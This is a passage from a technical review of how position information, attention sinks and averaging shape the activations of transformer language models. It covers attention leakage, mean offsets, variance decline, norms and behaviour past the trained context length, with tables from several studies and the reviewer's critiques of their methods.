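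The residual stream is the other source of position dependence in queries and keys. Activations that differ with position produce queries and keys that also differ, and rotating them does not remove the difference. Ruscio and colleagues trace part of this difference to the activation at position 0.

The two sources work together. A growing denominator changes the attention weights, but by the identity above, it cannot change the mean output if all values have the same mean and the head has no preference among them. The mean can change because the first token has an unusual value and the head's preferences make its attention weights covary with the values.

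Ruscio and colleagues ran 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens through models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of positions and predicted the attention score from the distance between them, fitting a separate value for each distance. They then added the two absolute positions as linear predictors and used the increase in explained variance as their measure of leakage.

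Averaged over heads, it was 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B. The highest value for a single head was 0.24, in Mistral. In Llama, random tokens gave about the same average as prose, so the effect does not come from the way Wikipedia articles begin.

Ruscio and colleagues then removed the causal mask, which let every token attend to the whole passage, and repeated the measurement. They attribute the leakage that disappears to the mask and the rest to the residual stream.

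| Query position | Llama, mask | Llama, no mask | Qwen, mask | Qwen, no mask | Mistral, mask | Mistral, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.114 | 0.254 | 0.050 | 0.313 | 0.161 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.070 | 0.078 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
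| 100–199 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

At the first five positions, the mask accounts for 80% of the leakage in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. Total leakage falls by about a factor of four at the next few positions and is small after the first 25 tokens. At positions 5 to 11, removing the mask does not reduce the leakage in Llama or Mistral.

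These percentages only roughly separate the two causes, because removing the mask also changes the activations that produce the scores, and the models never trained without it. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that adding the two contributions is an approximation. They measure scores before the softmax, so a layer's softmax denominator cannot affect the scores in that layer. The mask can affect them only through what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. The "mask share" therefore measures how much the leakage falls when the whole model runs without a mask.

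The shares also depend on how the results are averaged. For Mistral, the mask's share is 49% at the first five positions and 88% in the average over all heads and sampled pairs, but 34% in the average of the ratios for individual layers. Mistral has a larger mask share than Llama in the average over all pairs, which changes the ranking of the models.

To test the role of the first token, Ruscio and colleagues replaced its embedding (its input vector) in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random token. With the mask removed, leakage at the first five positions fell from 0.115 to 0.068. The reported 40% reduction is relative only to the leakage that remains without a mask. The same drop is about 16% of the total leakage with the mask in place.

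The first token is also an incomplete explanation in other ways. Replacing its activation at layer 11 with an average from the middle of the same passage reduced the leakage by 22%, but doing so at every layer increased it by 28%. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the increase to variation between prompts in an activation that is normally constant. However, these tests remove the mask, so position 0 attends to the whole passage and its activation already varies. The result shows that the opening embedding matters, but it does not measure how much position information the first token supplies during normal use.

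Ruscio and colleagues also looked for a single location for the leakage in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the direction in the stream that best predicts position reduced the leakage by 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the sink reduced it by 8%, less than the 17% from switching off 52 random heads. Position information therefore appears to be spread over several directions and many heads, which is compatible with the roughly ten-dimensional offsets that Song and Zhong found.

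### How offsets spread through the layers

To measure the offsets, Dong and colleagues continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with several combinations of position encoding and attention pattern, then averaged the activations at each position over about 32,000 texts. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct means, and the means at later positions were similar. By the seventh layer, the means were distinct at every position in the 2,048-token window.

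Dong and colleagues' best evidence for the source of this pattern comes from models in which each token can attend only to the last 512 tokens, so information from the start can travel at most one window further with each layer. They compared the mean at each position with the mean at a position too late to have received any information from the start, and counted the position as distinct if the cosine between the two was below 0.99. After the first layer, only the initial tokens were distinct, and each further layer added about 512 positions.

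This limit exists because, if the text has the same statistical properties throughout, two tokens that cannot receive information from the start have the same distribution of inputs, and so the same mean. In a model that encodes only relative distance, their means can differ only after information about the start has reached at least one of them.

Dong and colleagues next deleted parts of the value vectors and measured the effect on perplexity. They compared the first four tokens with a later group, which ran from token 4 to token 256 in the two models adapted from TinyLlama and from token 32 to token 256 in the larger models. In the table, "offset" means the mean offset of the value vector, and "whole mean" means its full per-position mean, including the average over all positions.

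| Model | Unmodified | Offset deleted, first four | Whole mean deleted, first four | Whole value deleted, first four | Offset deleted, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | >1,000 | 17.20 | 16.27 | 6.60 |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | >1,000 | 37.92 | 8.03 | 6.52 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 217.13 | 9.51 | 9.51 | 7.98 |
| TinyLlama, RoPE | 6.06 | >1,000 | 12.28 | 11.98 | 6.11 |
| TinyLlama, NoPE | 7.56 | >1,000 | >1,000 | >1,000 | 10.23 |

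Deleting the offsets of the first four tokens severely degrades Llama-3-8B, while deleting those of later tokens barely changes it. Dong and colleagues conclude that the first tokens act as anchors for the position information of later tokens. Deleting the later tokens' offsets affects the NoPE model somewhat more, raising its perplexity from 7.56 to 10.23.

### Position information or a disturbed sink

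The other columns of the table count against this explanation for the RoPE models. If Llama-3-8B failed because it lost position information, deleting the whole value vector should do at least as much damage, since that also removes the offset. But deleting it raises perplexity only to 16.27, so the severe damage from removing only the offset must come from what remains.

The first token's value vector is usually small. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found that its norm was close to zero in several models and that setting it to zero reduced performance only slightly. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) puts it at a third to a tenth of the typical norm in the same head. Suppose the mean value vector at position 0 is zero and the average over all positions is μ. The offset is then −μ, and subtracting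 it changes the value from zero to μ. If a head gives the first token 80% of its attention, the subtraction would add a large vector, 0.8μ, to the head's output at every later token.

This accounts for the difference between the columns, but Dong and colleagues did not test it. One could test it by replacing the first token's value with an ordinary value of the same small norm. If perplexity stayed low, the size of the injected vector would be the likely cause.

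The value vectors of sink tokens can matter even when they are small. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that they point in roughly the opposite direction to the values of other tokens. Setting the sink values to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model caused heads that normally contribute little to write in the direction common to the other tokens. This effect could explain why Llama-3-8B loses some accuracy when the whole sink value is removed, even if that value carries no position information.

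In Llama-2-7B, a few coordinates of the residual stream are very large at the first token and also at the first full stop or line break, wherever that falls, so they do not simply mark a fixed position. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting four of these large values to zero made perplexity infinite, while setting them to their averages left it at 5.47. The tokens with these values attract attention, and the vector they then contribute is nearly the same for all later tokens. A constant of this kind is part of the global mean and does not create differences between positions.

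In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on newer models and found that the effect varied widely. Perplexity rose from 7 to more than 18,000 in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Using average values again caused almost no harm in either model. Damaging a sink can thus ruin a model's predictions whether or not the sink supplies position information, so perplexity is a poor test of whether it does.

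Dong and colleagues also measured the cosine between the per-position means before and after each deletion, for positions past token 256. In Llama-3-8B, it averaged 0.21 when they deleted the first tokens' offsets and 0.75 when they deleted the whole values. However, these means include the global mean, which can keep the cosine high even if the offsets change. Deleting a value also leaves the attention weight on the first token intact, and that weight still scales the contribution of all the others. The window experiment is better evidence that position information spreads from the start, because it doesn't damage the model.

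### Why the offsets persist after the early positions

The leakage in attention scores is small after 25 tokens, yet the mean offsets in deeper layers are distinct at all 2,048 positions. One reason is that the two measurements differ greatly in sensitivity. If a coordinate's mean typically shifts by 0.1 standard deviations with position, position explains only 1% of the variance. But with 32,000 texts, the sampling error in each mean is about 0.006 standard deviations, so the shift is easy to detect.

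The leakage measure may also be biased toward early positions. Queries at positions 0 to 4 form 15 pairs with themselves and earlier tokens, and a third of those pairs involve the token at position 0. For a query at position 200, only one pair in 201 does. If the first token has unusual scores with every query, it will contribute much more to the early groups even if its effect on each query doesn't weaken at later positions.

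Repeated averaging also carries the influence of early tokens further into the text. Under uniform attention, the first token's share at position 99 is 1% after one layer. If a second layer averages the outputs of the first, the share is the mean of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100, or 5.2%. At position 999, the second layer raises the share from 0.1% to 0.75%. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for RoPE in a mathematical model. Within one layer, RoPE reduces attention to distant tokens, but over several layers the causal mask counteracts this by increasing the influence of early tokens.

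Deeper layers can therefore have distinct means at late positions even though one layer's attention changes little from one token to the next. This fits the progression from the first to the seventh layer in TinyLlama, but Ruscio et al. and Dong et al. studied different models, and neither group compared attention leakage with offset size in the same model.

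## Variance and norm along the sequence

An attention head averages more value vectors at later positions, and an average over many independent values varies less than an average over a few. Position can therefore change how much activations differ from text to text even if their mean stays the same. The norm of the whole activation may barely change, because attention supplies only part of the residual stream.

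### How averaging reduces variance

Take one coordinate of a head's output, o = Σ_j a_j v_j, where the weights a_j sum to 1. Suppose that the values v_j are independent of each other and of the weights, and that they all have the same mean and the same variance σ². The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, so for given weights

Var(o) = σ² Σ_j a_j².

Under uniform attention over n tokens, each weight is 1/n and the variance is σ²/n, so the standard deviation at 4,096 tokens is a sixteenth of its value at 16 tokens.

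For uneven weights, the effective number of attended tokens is

n_eff = 1 / Σ_j a_j².

An attention head's effective number of tokens is the number of equally weighted tokens that would give the same variance. A head that gives half its attention to one token and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others has an effective number of about 4.

Longer sequences raise the effective number even when a head gives one token a much higher attention score than the rest. Suppose that token's score is 8.3 higher than all the others, which are equal. Its weight is 99.6% among 16 tokens, about 50% among 4,096 and 6% among 65,536. The effective number rises from 1 to 4 and then to about 300. The variance of the head's output therefore hardly changes while that token has nearly all the weight, but falls to about a quarter of its initial value by the time the token's weight drops to half.

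An attention sink complicates the calculation because a fixed opening token has the same value in every text and adds no variance. If it gets K times the weight of any other token, the output variance at position i is

σ² i / (K + i)².

The standard deviation rises until position K and falls afterwards. With K = 1,000, it is 1.7 times as large at position 1,000 as at position 100, and by position 10,000 it has returned to its position-100 level. A head with a strong sink can therefore become more variable over much of the trained window.

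### Where language breaks the assumptions

The tokens of a real text are not independent, since they share a subject, a style and often a vocabulary. If the values at any two positions have correlation ρ, the variance becomes

Var(o) = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n_eff].

With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation falls by only a fifth as the effective number rises from 16 to 4,096, whereas for independent values it would fall by a factor of 16. The remaining variance is between texts, because the average within each text converges to a different value.

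Attention weights also depend on content. In the earlier example of a head that gives +1 tokens three times the weight of −1 tokens, the variance approaches 0.56/n, whereas the formula for independent weights gives 1.25/n. Both decline as 1/n, but the formula overestimates the variance by more than a factor of two.

*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) states a theorem that allows for such weights. It assumes a fixed query, independent tokens from a finite vocabulary, and value vectors that average to zero. Under these assumptions, the variance of each output coordinate goes to zero as the length N grows. The finite vocabulary limits how far the attention scores can differ, so no token's weight can exceed a constant divided by N.

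Their proof has a gap in how it handles the cross products between tokens. It keeps only the pairs whose values have the same sign, then sets the expected products to zero, although such products are never negative and usually positive. The conclusion is still correct. A head's output is the average of exp(score) × value over the tokens, divided by the average of exp(score). By the law of large numbers, both averages approach constants, so the output does too, even if the values don't average to zero.

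### The decline in a pretrained model

Li and colleagues looked for the decline in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. At each length N, they ran 100 sequences and took the standard deviation of one fixed coordinate of the attention output. The standard deviation fell roughly as N^−0.5 for random tokens with the position encoding removed, as the theory predicts. It also fell clearly, though less regularly, for random tokens with the encoding in place and for consecutive sentences of ordinary prose.

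With 100 sequences, the error in each standard deviation is about 7%, which is small compared with the decline. But the measurement covers one coordinate in the first layer, where the decline should be strongest because values depend only on the tokens themselves. In deeper layers, each value already includes information from the rest of the text, which makes values within a text more alike and raises ρ. The trained model of Chi and colleagues fits this, since variance kept declining with position only in its lowest layer. Li and colleagues write of "today's frontier LLMs", but they measure only one pretrained model, and it is small.

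### Normalizing the attention output

To test whether the decline harms predictions, Li and colleagues trained a model with one attention head followed by a feed-forward network, without a residual stream or normalization. One task was to return the class of the item with the highest priority (argmax retrieval), and the other was to return the value stored under a given key (dictionary lookup). Item order doesn't matter in either task, so position encoding plays no part. Training sequences had up to 16 items and test sequences up to 16,384.

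On longer sequences, each coordinate of the attention output clustered more tightly around its mean. Within a single output vector, the average over coordinates also moved away from its training level, and the variance over coordinates fell. These two statistics determine the vector's norm, because the squared norm of a vector with D coordinates is D times the sum of the variance and the squared average. The feed-forward network therefore received inputs unlike those it was trained on.

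Li and colleagues then inserted layer normalization directly after the attention output. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 training runs.

| Task and model | 16 items (%) | 256 (%) | 1,024 (%) | 4,096 (%) | 16,384 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax, unmodified | 99.6 | 93.7 | 78.0 | 44.2 | 20.8 |
| Argmax, normalized | 99.6 | 94.8 | 81.0 | 49.2 | 22.6 |
| Lookup, unmodified | 99.3 | 89.5 | 67.6 | 38.7 | 17.8 |
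| Lookup, normalized | 99.4 | 90.7 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 22.4 |

In argmax retrieval, normalization gives a statistically significant improvement at every length from 32 items up, but the gain never exceeds about five points, and accuracy still falls steeply as length grows. Training on longer sequences helped far more. When Li and colleagues trained with up to 256 items, accuracy on dictionary lookup at 16,384 items rose from 17.8% to 77.8% without normalization, and normalization added another 4.8 points.

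A small gain is consistent with the algebra. At long sequence lengths, the output is a constant vector plus a text-specific part that shrinks as N^−0.5. Normalization rescales both together, so it restores the vector's norm but leaves the text-specific part just as small relative to the constant. Li and colleagues found that the variance of individual coordinates kept falling in the normalized model. They also found that its attention weights were less spread out at long lengths, which may account for some of the gain.

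Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer with one head may not represent a real language model. A pre-layernorm transformer already normalizes the input to each feed-forward network, but after adding the attention output to the stream. Their experiment cannot show whether a second normalization would help in such a model.

Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, reached a similar remedy using a different task. Their models see a sequence of distinct tokens and must give equal probability to every token that has not appeared. With uniform attention over s tokens, each token lowers its own score through a term multiplied by 1/s. Zsámboki and colleagues prove that if a model separates absent from present tokens by a score gap of at least C at lengths 1 and 2, and meets a further balance condition, it still separates them at any length s. However,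 the guaranteed gap at length s is only 2C/s.

If C is 10, an absent token is guaranteed to be at least 22,000 times as likely as a present one at sequence length 2, but this guaranteed minimum falls to 2.7 times at length 20. Here averaging dilutes a signal the model needs, whether or not the output varies between texts. Normalization recovers part of that signal. The average of s perpendicular unit vectors has length 1/√s, so rescaling it to length 1 raises each token's share from 1/s to 1/√s, or from 1% to 10% at 100 tokens.

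Zsámboki and colleagues repeated the maximum-retrieval task with 100 models trained on 5 to 16 items. Normalizing after the attention average improved accuracy on longer sequences, as Li and colleagues found. Two-layer transformers with RoPE also did better on nested brackets when they normalized after each block's update. The benefit appeared in only one of two simpler formal languages, and only up to a length of 460. Zsámboki and colleagues show distributions over training runs instead of average gains, so the effect is hard to compare with Li and colleagues' five-point average gain. All their models are small and trained on artificial tasks.

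### Why the whole activation need not shrink

The residual stream keeps the token's own contribution and adds the attention output to it. Suppose the token's own part has length 10 and is perpendicular to the attention part. Suppose also that the attention part has length 4 at an effective number of 16 and shrinks with the standard deviation, so that it has length 0.25 at an effective number of 4,096. The length of the sum falls from

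√(10² + 4²) = 10.77

to

√(10² + 0.25²) = 10.00.

A sixteenfold decline in the attention part thus reduces the norm by only 7%. If a concept's direction lies in the attention part, its score could also fall sixteenfold.

The attention part may also decline much less than this, because a layer has many heads and some attend to only a few tokens at any length. Correlation between value vectors also limits how far it can fall. The feed-forward networks then respond to the heads' output, and the derivation doesn't limit the size of their own outputs.

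### More directions and more overlap with the past

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that whole activations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B spread over more directions at later positions in web text and other documents. This seems at first to contradict the idea of declining variance.

They measured this "intrinsic dimension" by scaling every activation to length 1, averaging the squared cosine between activations from different texts at the same position, and taking the reciprocal. If the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine is 1/k and the measure equals k. In general, the measure equals 1/Σλ_i², where λ_i is the share of squared length along the ith principal direction. The effective number of attended tokens uses the same formula, with tokens in place of directions.

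The measure rose steadily with position in both models. It stayed nearly constant when Lubana and colleagues shuffled the activations within each text, so the rise depends on their order. But because they don't subtract the mean activation, a change in the mean can also affect the result. If the mean accounts for half the squared length and the deviations spread evenly over 100 other directions, the measure is about 4. Lowering the mean's share to 40% raises the measure to about 6, although the deviations still cover the same 100 directions. At position 0 of a model with a fixed opening token, all the activations are identical and the measure is exactly 1.

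Lubana and colleagues also measured how much of an activation overlaps with earlier ones in the same text. They subtracted the average over texts and projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it. With 500 earlier tokens, this space accounted for up to 80% of the variance.

That figure overstates how well the past predicts an activation. Any 500 linearly independent vectors span 12% of the dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional stream, and they capture more than 12% of the variance if activations vary mostly along a few shared directions. The projection also uses the current activation to find the best combination of earlier ones. When Lubana and colleagues trained a module to reconstruct activations in Gemma-2-2B from weighted averages of earlier ones, it explained 29% of the variance on stories, 33% on code and 40% on web text. Even this module uses the current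 activation to compute its attention weights.

These findings are compatible with the decline in attention variance. Li and colleagues measured the output of one attention layer, while Lubana and colleagues measured the residual stream after many layers had written to it. Scaling the activations to length 1 also removes their size, so the intrinsic dimension carries no information about total variance. For example, if the variances along two directions change from 90 and 10 to 40 each, the total falls from 100 to 80, but the effective number of directions rises from 1.2 to 2.

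Averaging can make later outputs both vary less between texts and resemble their recent predecessors more closely. If values are independent and attention is uniform, the outputs after n and n + k tokens have correlation √(n/(n + k)). For a gap of 20 tokens, this is 0.58 when n is 10 and 0.99 when n is 1,000. Lubana and colleagues found that the similarity between activations 5 to 20 tokens apart changes with position, although the residual stream contains much besides running averages.

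They use the overlap with the past to split each activation into two parts:

h_t = predictable part + novel part.

A learned attention operation predicts part of each activation from earlier activations in the text. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates its input with a few active directions from a large dictionary, then describes the remainder. Standard sparse autoencoders process each position separately and assume that the number of active directions has the same distribution at every position. This assumption fits poorly when intrinsic dimension rises with position.

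On Gemma-2-2B, the two-part method reconstructs activations about as well as standard autoencoders. The predictable part makes up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by norm but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explains 64% to 66%. Lubana and colleagues consider the 74% to 81% consistent with their earlier 80%, but the earlier figure was a share of variance, not norm. The predictable part could have a large norm and still explain little variance if much of it changes little from token to token, because a constant component adds to the norm but not to the variance.

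### The first token's norm

The excess norm at position 0 is a separate case because it appears at one token and does not build up along the text. Ruscio and colleagues measured a first-token norm of about 594 in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, which fell to 248 at the last layer. In Mistral-7B, the norm reached 265 by layer 5 and rose to 326 at the last layer. They reported that the first token's norm was about 14 times the typical norm at later positions in both models, which implies a typical norm of about 42 in Llama and 19 in Mistral.

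The normalization before the feed-forward network regulates how large the first token's vector becomes, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. Once the vector is large, later layers can hardly change its direction. Peng and colleagues derive that a small addition changes the normalized vector by the addition's perpendicular component divided by the vector's norm. A perpendicular addition of length 10 would turn an activation of norm 594 by 1 degree and one of norm 42 by 13 degrees.

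Layer normalization may be necessary for the spike in the first token's norm. Baroni and colleagues produced a version of GPT-2 Medium without it, and that norm stayed between about 300 and 500 at every layer, much like the norms of other tokens.

Including the first token in an average over positions can create a false trend. If the first token has norm 594 and every other token has norm 42, the average norm is 97 for a text of 10 tokens, 48 for 100 tokens and 43 for 1,000. The average falls as the text gets longer, although the norms of the other tokens stay the same. The first token's large norm can also reverse a conclusion. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares sixteen models by a similarity measure on pooled activations. Only Gemma-3-12b, whose first token has 11 times the usual norm at layer 7, had a negative gap from a reference value. The gap changed from −17% to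 between +27% and +42% when the analysis used only the second token, scaled every token's activation to the same norm, or removed the leading principal component.

### Norm at ordinary positions

There is little direct evidence on norm drift after the first few tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva measured norms at the last token of the prompt, which allows only a rough inference about drift. Prompts differ in length, so their last tokens are at different positions, and any drift in the average norm adds to the variation in norm between prompts.

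In the Llama and Qwen models, the norm generally varied little at middle and later layers, so a large drift over the prompt lengths in the sample is unlikely. In Gemma, the norm varied much more at most layers, so a sizeable drift could go unnoticed. Neither result applies to texts longer than those prompts.

Attention keys offer indirect evidence of drift. *APE* (2025), which proposes a method for processing context passages in parallel, reports that key vectors are much shorter at the first few tokens and then lengthen slowly with position in all the models it tests. In a pre-layernorm model, keys are computed from a normalized copy of the stream, which removes the activation's overall norm, and RoPE rotates keys without changing their length. The rise therefore suggests that the direction of the activations changes gradually, but it does not show whether their norm also rises.

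*Short Data, Long Context* already uses a better design for this purpose. It repeats one block of 2,048 tokens 64 times to fill a 128,000-token window in Llama-4 Scout, then compares the same token across the copies. The cosine similarity between a token's activations in the first copy and in later copies falls further in deeper layers, but shows no steady trend along the sequence. With RoPE, if each copy attended only to itself, the copies would have identical activations apart from rounding error. Any larger difference must come from attention to earlier copies or from some other part of the model that depends on absolute position.

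That experiment leaves the norm unknown because cosine similarity ignores length. Recording the norm at the same 64 positions would show how it changes with position while the content is held constant, but a single repeated block would not give an estimate of the variance between texts. None of these studies plots the average norm or the total variance trace(S_t) against position for ordinary tokens in a current model, so even the direction of any norm drift is uncertain.

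## Past the trained context length

A transformer can process inputs longer than its trained window, but its predictions usually get much worse soon after the window ends. *LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Llama-2's perplexity on academic papers was 3.8 at 4,096 tokens, the model's trained length, and about 8,500 at twice that length. The per-position means also change at the trained length. This change seems to cause the worse predictions with some position encodings and only accompany them with others.

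### What is new to the model

RoPE rotates each pair of coordinates in a query or key by an angle proportional to position, at a different speed for each pair. In Llama-2, whose heads have 128 coordinates, the fastest pair turns one radian per token, which adds up to about 650 full turns over the 4,096-token training window. The slowest pair turns only 27 degrees over the same window. At a distance of 8,192 tokens it turns 54 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training. Distances longer than the window therefore produce new angles only in the slow pairs, because the faster pairs already completed full turns within it.

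Han and colleagues found that the largest attention scores in Llama-2 rise well above their usual level past 4,096 tokens. They also argue that scores must grow without limit for attention to keep distinguishing ever larger distances. Under RoPE, scores can't grow without limit if queries and keys have fixed length, because rotation preserves length and the score cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. The rise in Llama-2 must come from new angles that align queries and keys more closely, from changes in the queries and keys themselves, or from both.

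Tokens past the trained length also attend to more tokens than any did in training. If the attention scores in a head differ by at most B, no attention weight over n tokens exceeds e^B/n. The entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, is then at least ln n − B. Each doubling of the length raises this minimum by about 0.69. In Llama-2, the entropy keeps growing past the trained length. As at shorter lengths, higher entropy tends to reduce the variance of a head's output.

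The mean offsets can also leave their earlier range. In the earlier example, where a head gives the first token 1,000 times the weight of any other, the first token's share falls to 33% by position 2,048, 20% by position 4,096 and 11% by position 8,192. If the trained window ends at 2,048, every mean in training came from a share of at least 33%. A coordinate that rises steadily through the window, like those Yu and colleagues found, may keep rising after it.

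Han and colleagues restored Llama-2's predictions without retraining by letting each token attend only to the first few tokens and the most recent 4,096, and by capping token distances at 4,096. Perplexity was 3.3 at about 8,000 tokens and 6.5 at 32,000. Because the method removes unseen distances and additional tokens together, the results can't be used to determine how much each contributes to the failure.

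### Six small models on longer inputs

Dong and colleagues ran their six TinyLlama variants, which differ in these respects, on texts of 8,192 tokens. All six were trained with a window of 2,048 tokens. For each position past the window, they computed the highest cosine similarity between its mean and the mean at any position inside the window. They also tracked perplexity along the text. The middle columns of the table follow from each design.

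| Position encoding | Attention | Unseen distances | More attended tokens | Means and perplexity past 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | All earlier tokens | No encoding | Yes | Both change sharply |
| RoPE | All earlier tokens | Yes | Yes | Both change sharply |
| ALiBi | All earlier tokens | Yes | Yes | Both change sharply |
| NoPE | Last 512 tokens | No encoding | No | Both change sharply |
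| NoPE | Last 80 tokens | No encoding | No | Both stable |
| RoPE | Last 512 tokens | No | No | Both stable |

The NoPE model with a 512-token attention window is the most informative case. Its heads never attend to more tokens than they did in training, and it has no explicit encoding of distance. Yet its perplexity on books rises from 12.86 at 2,048 tokens to 713.51 at 4,096. If the text has the same statistical properties throughout, the first layer receives nothing new at late positions, so the failure must build up in the residual stream. A shift in the means could be one cause.

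The 80-token model remains stable because its training includes some positions where the mean no longer changes. Information moves at most one attention window per layer, so information from the start of the text can reach only about the first 1,760 positions in TinyLlama's 22 layers. All later positions have the same mean. With a 512-token window the limit is 11,264, so the means can keep changing throughout the test. The RoPE model with the 512-token window has the same limit but remains stable. It may rely less on the mean offsets because its rotations already encode the order of nearby tokens, but the experiment doesn't test this.

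### Larger models

Dong and colleagues repeated the test on two larger RoPE models and on a small NoPE model that they trained from scratch. The table gives the similarity between the means at twice the trained window length and the means inside the window. Its last two columns give the average attention to the initial tokens from positions inside the window and from positions between 1.5 and 2 times its length.

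| Model | Trained window | Perplexity in window | Perplexity at twice the window | Similarity of means | Attention to initial tokens, in window | Attention, 1.5–2 times window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8,192 | 6.74 | >1,000 | 0.30 | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| Yi-9B | 4,096 | 7.08 | 102.58 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.056 |
| NoPE, from scratch | 2,048 | 11.75 | 351.49 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.0006 |

The similarity doesn't predict how badly a model fails. Yi-9B has both the lowest similarity and the lowest perplexity past the window, and the NoPE model fails badly with a similarity of 0.71.

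As in the deletion tests, these cosines include the part of the mean common to all positions, so a high value is only weak evidence that the offsets agree. For example, if the shared mean has length 10 and the offset at one position has length 1 and is perpendicular to it, reversing the offset still leaves a cosine of 0.98.

A low cosine, however, implies a change too large to be an ordinary offset. For the cosine to fall to 0.30 with the shared mean intact, the mean would have to gain a perpendicular component more than three times as long as the shared mean. Alternatively, the shared mean may have shrunk. The loss of the attention sink makes this plausible, because a sink can add nearly the same vector to every later token. The values of 0.30 and 0.24 may therefore partly reflect the loss of that vector rather than a continuation of the drift inside the window.

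*How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (Sun and Hsieh, 2024) handles this problem by subtracting a baseline, the average cosine between unrelated activations. A cosine of 0.95 indicates close similarity if the baseline is 0.3, but not if it is 0.99. The baseline also measures the size of the mean offset, because the average pairwise cosine of activations scaled to length 1 equals the squared length of their mean. The rest of their squared length is variance.

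In a small RoPE model with a trained window of 1,024 tokens, the baseline was extremely high in deep layers on artificial sequences of 16,000 tokens, so most of the activations' squared length there came from a component they all shared. The artificial text may have caused this, since Sun and Hsieh also found that the baseline rises when the preceding text is less regular.

Other measurements on Llama models also show that the activations change past the window. *LongLLaDA* (2025) plots the queries and keys of Llama-3-8B and finds separate clusters for tokens before and after position 8,192. The plots use t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances, so they don't show how far apart the clusters are.

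In *Mesa-Extrapolation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked individual coordinates in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used each coordinate's value at position 4,096 as a threshold and took crossing it as a sign of failure. Any steady trend would cross such a threshold at the end of the window, whether or not it did harm, so their comparison of two remedies is more useful. With dynamic NTK scaling, which slows RoPE's rotations on long inputs, the values crossed the threshold near 12,000 tokens. With ReRoPE, which caps the distance between tokens but leaves all of them visible, they did not cross it. Capping distances therefore kept these coordinates in range even though the number of attended tokens kept growing.

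### Context extension as interpolation

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) divides methods for longer inputs into those that map new positions onto the range a model already supports and those that enlarge that range. Dynamic NTK scaling raises the RoPE base as the input gets longer, which keeps the slow rotations closer to the angles used in training. Dong and colleagues found that the pattern of mean offsets then stretches across positions too, so a late position in the extended model has a mean like that of an earlier position in the original.

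The effective ratio measures the stretching. Each position's mean in the extended model was matched to the most similar mean in the original model. The ratio is the last position whose match is the end of the old window, divided by the old window length. For example, if position 4,200 is the last to match position 2,048, the end of the old window, the ratio is 2.05. The similarity in the table is the cosine between the matched means, averaged over layers.

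| Model and method | Target length | Effective ratio | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, dynamic NTK | 4,096 | 2.05 | 0.99 | 6.00 |
| RoPE, dynamic NTK | 8,192 | 3.75 | 0.96 | 6.78 |
| NoPE, all scores × 1.2 | 4,096 | 2.56 | 0.98 | 8.95 |
| NoPE, all scores × 1.3 | 8,192 | 4.30 | 0.94 | 17.87 |
| NoPE, initial-token scores × 1.2 | 4,096 | 2.38 | 0.94 | 9.82 |
| NoPE, initial-token scores × 1.3 | 8,192 | 4.10 | 0.91 | 32.78 |

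The NoPE models have no rotations to slow, so the method multiplies their attention scores by a constant instead. This can stretch the offsets, as in the head with a strong sink. If the first token gets 1,000 times the weight of any other, doubling the ratio to 2,000 gives it the same share at position 2t as it had at position t. That requires multiplying the score difference by ln 2,000 / ln 1,000, or 1.10. For a fourfold stretch, the factor is 1.20. Scaling only the scores for the initial tokens gave similar ratios, which suggests that the stretching works mainly through those tokens.

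A cosine similarity of 0.99 between two means corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees. If both means have length 10, they differ by a vector of length 1.4, which could be as large as the offset itself. A similarity of 0.99 therefore does not show that the offsets match to within 1%.

### Offset tables after extension

Because of this stretching, mean offsets stored for each position in the original model are wrong for the extended model. With a ratio of 2.05, the extended model's mean at position 2,000 is closest to the stored mean for position 976. Suppose a coordinate's mean rises evenly from 0 to 2 over the original 2,048 tokens. At position 2,000, its mean in the extended model is then about 0.95, but the stored mean is 1.95. Subtracting the stored mean leaves an error of −1.0, about as large as the drift it was meant to remove.

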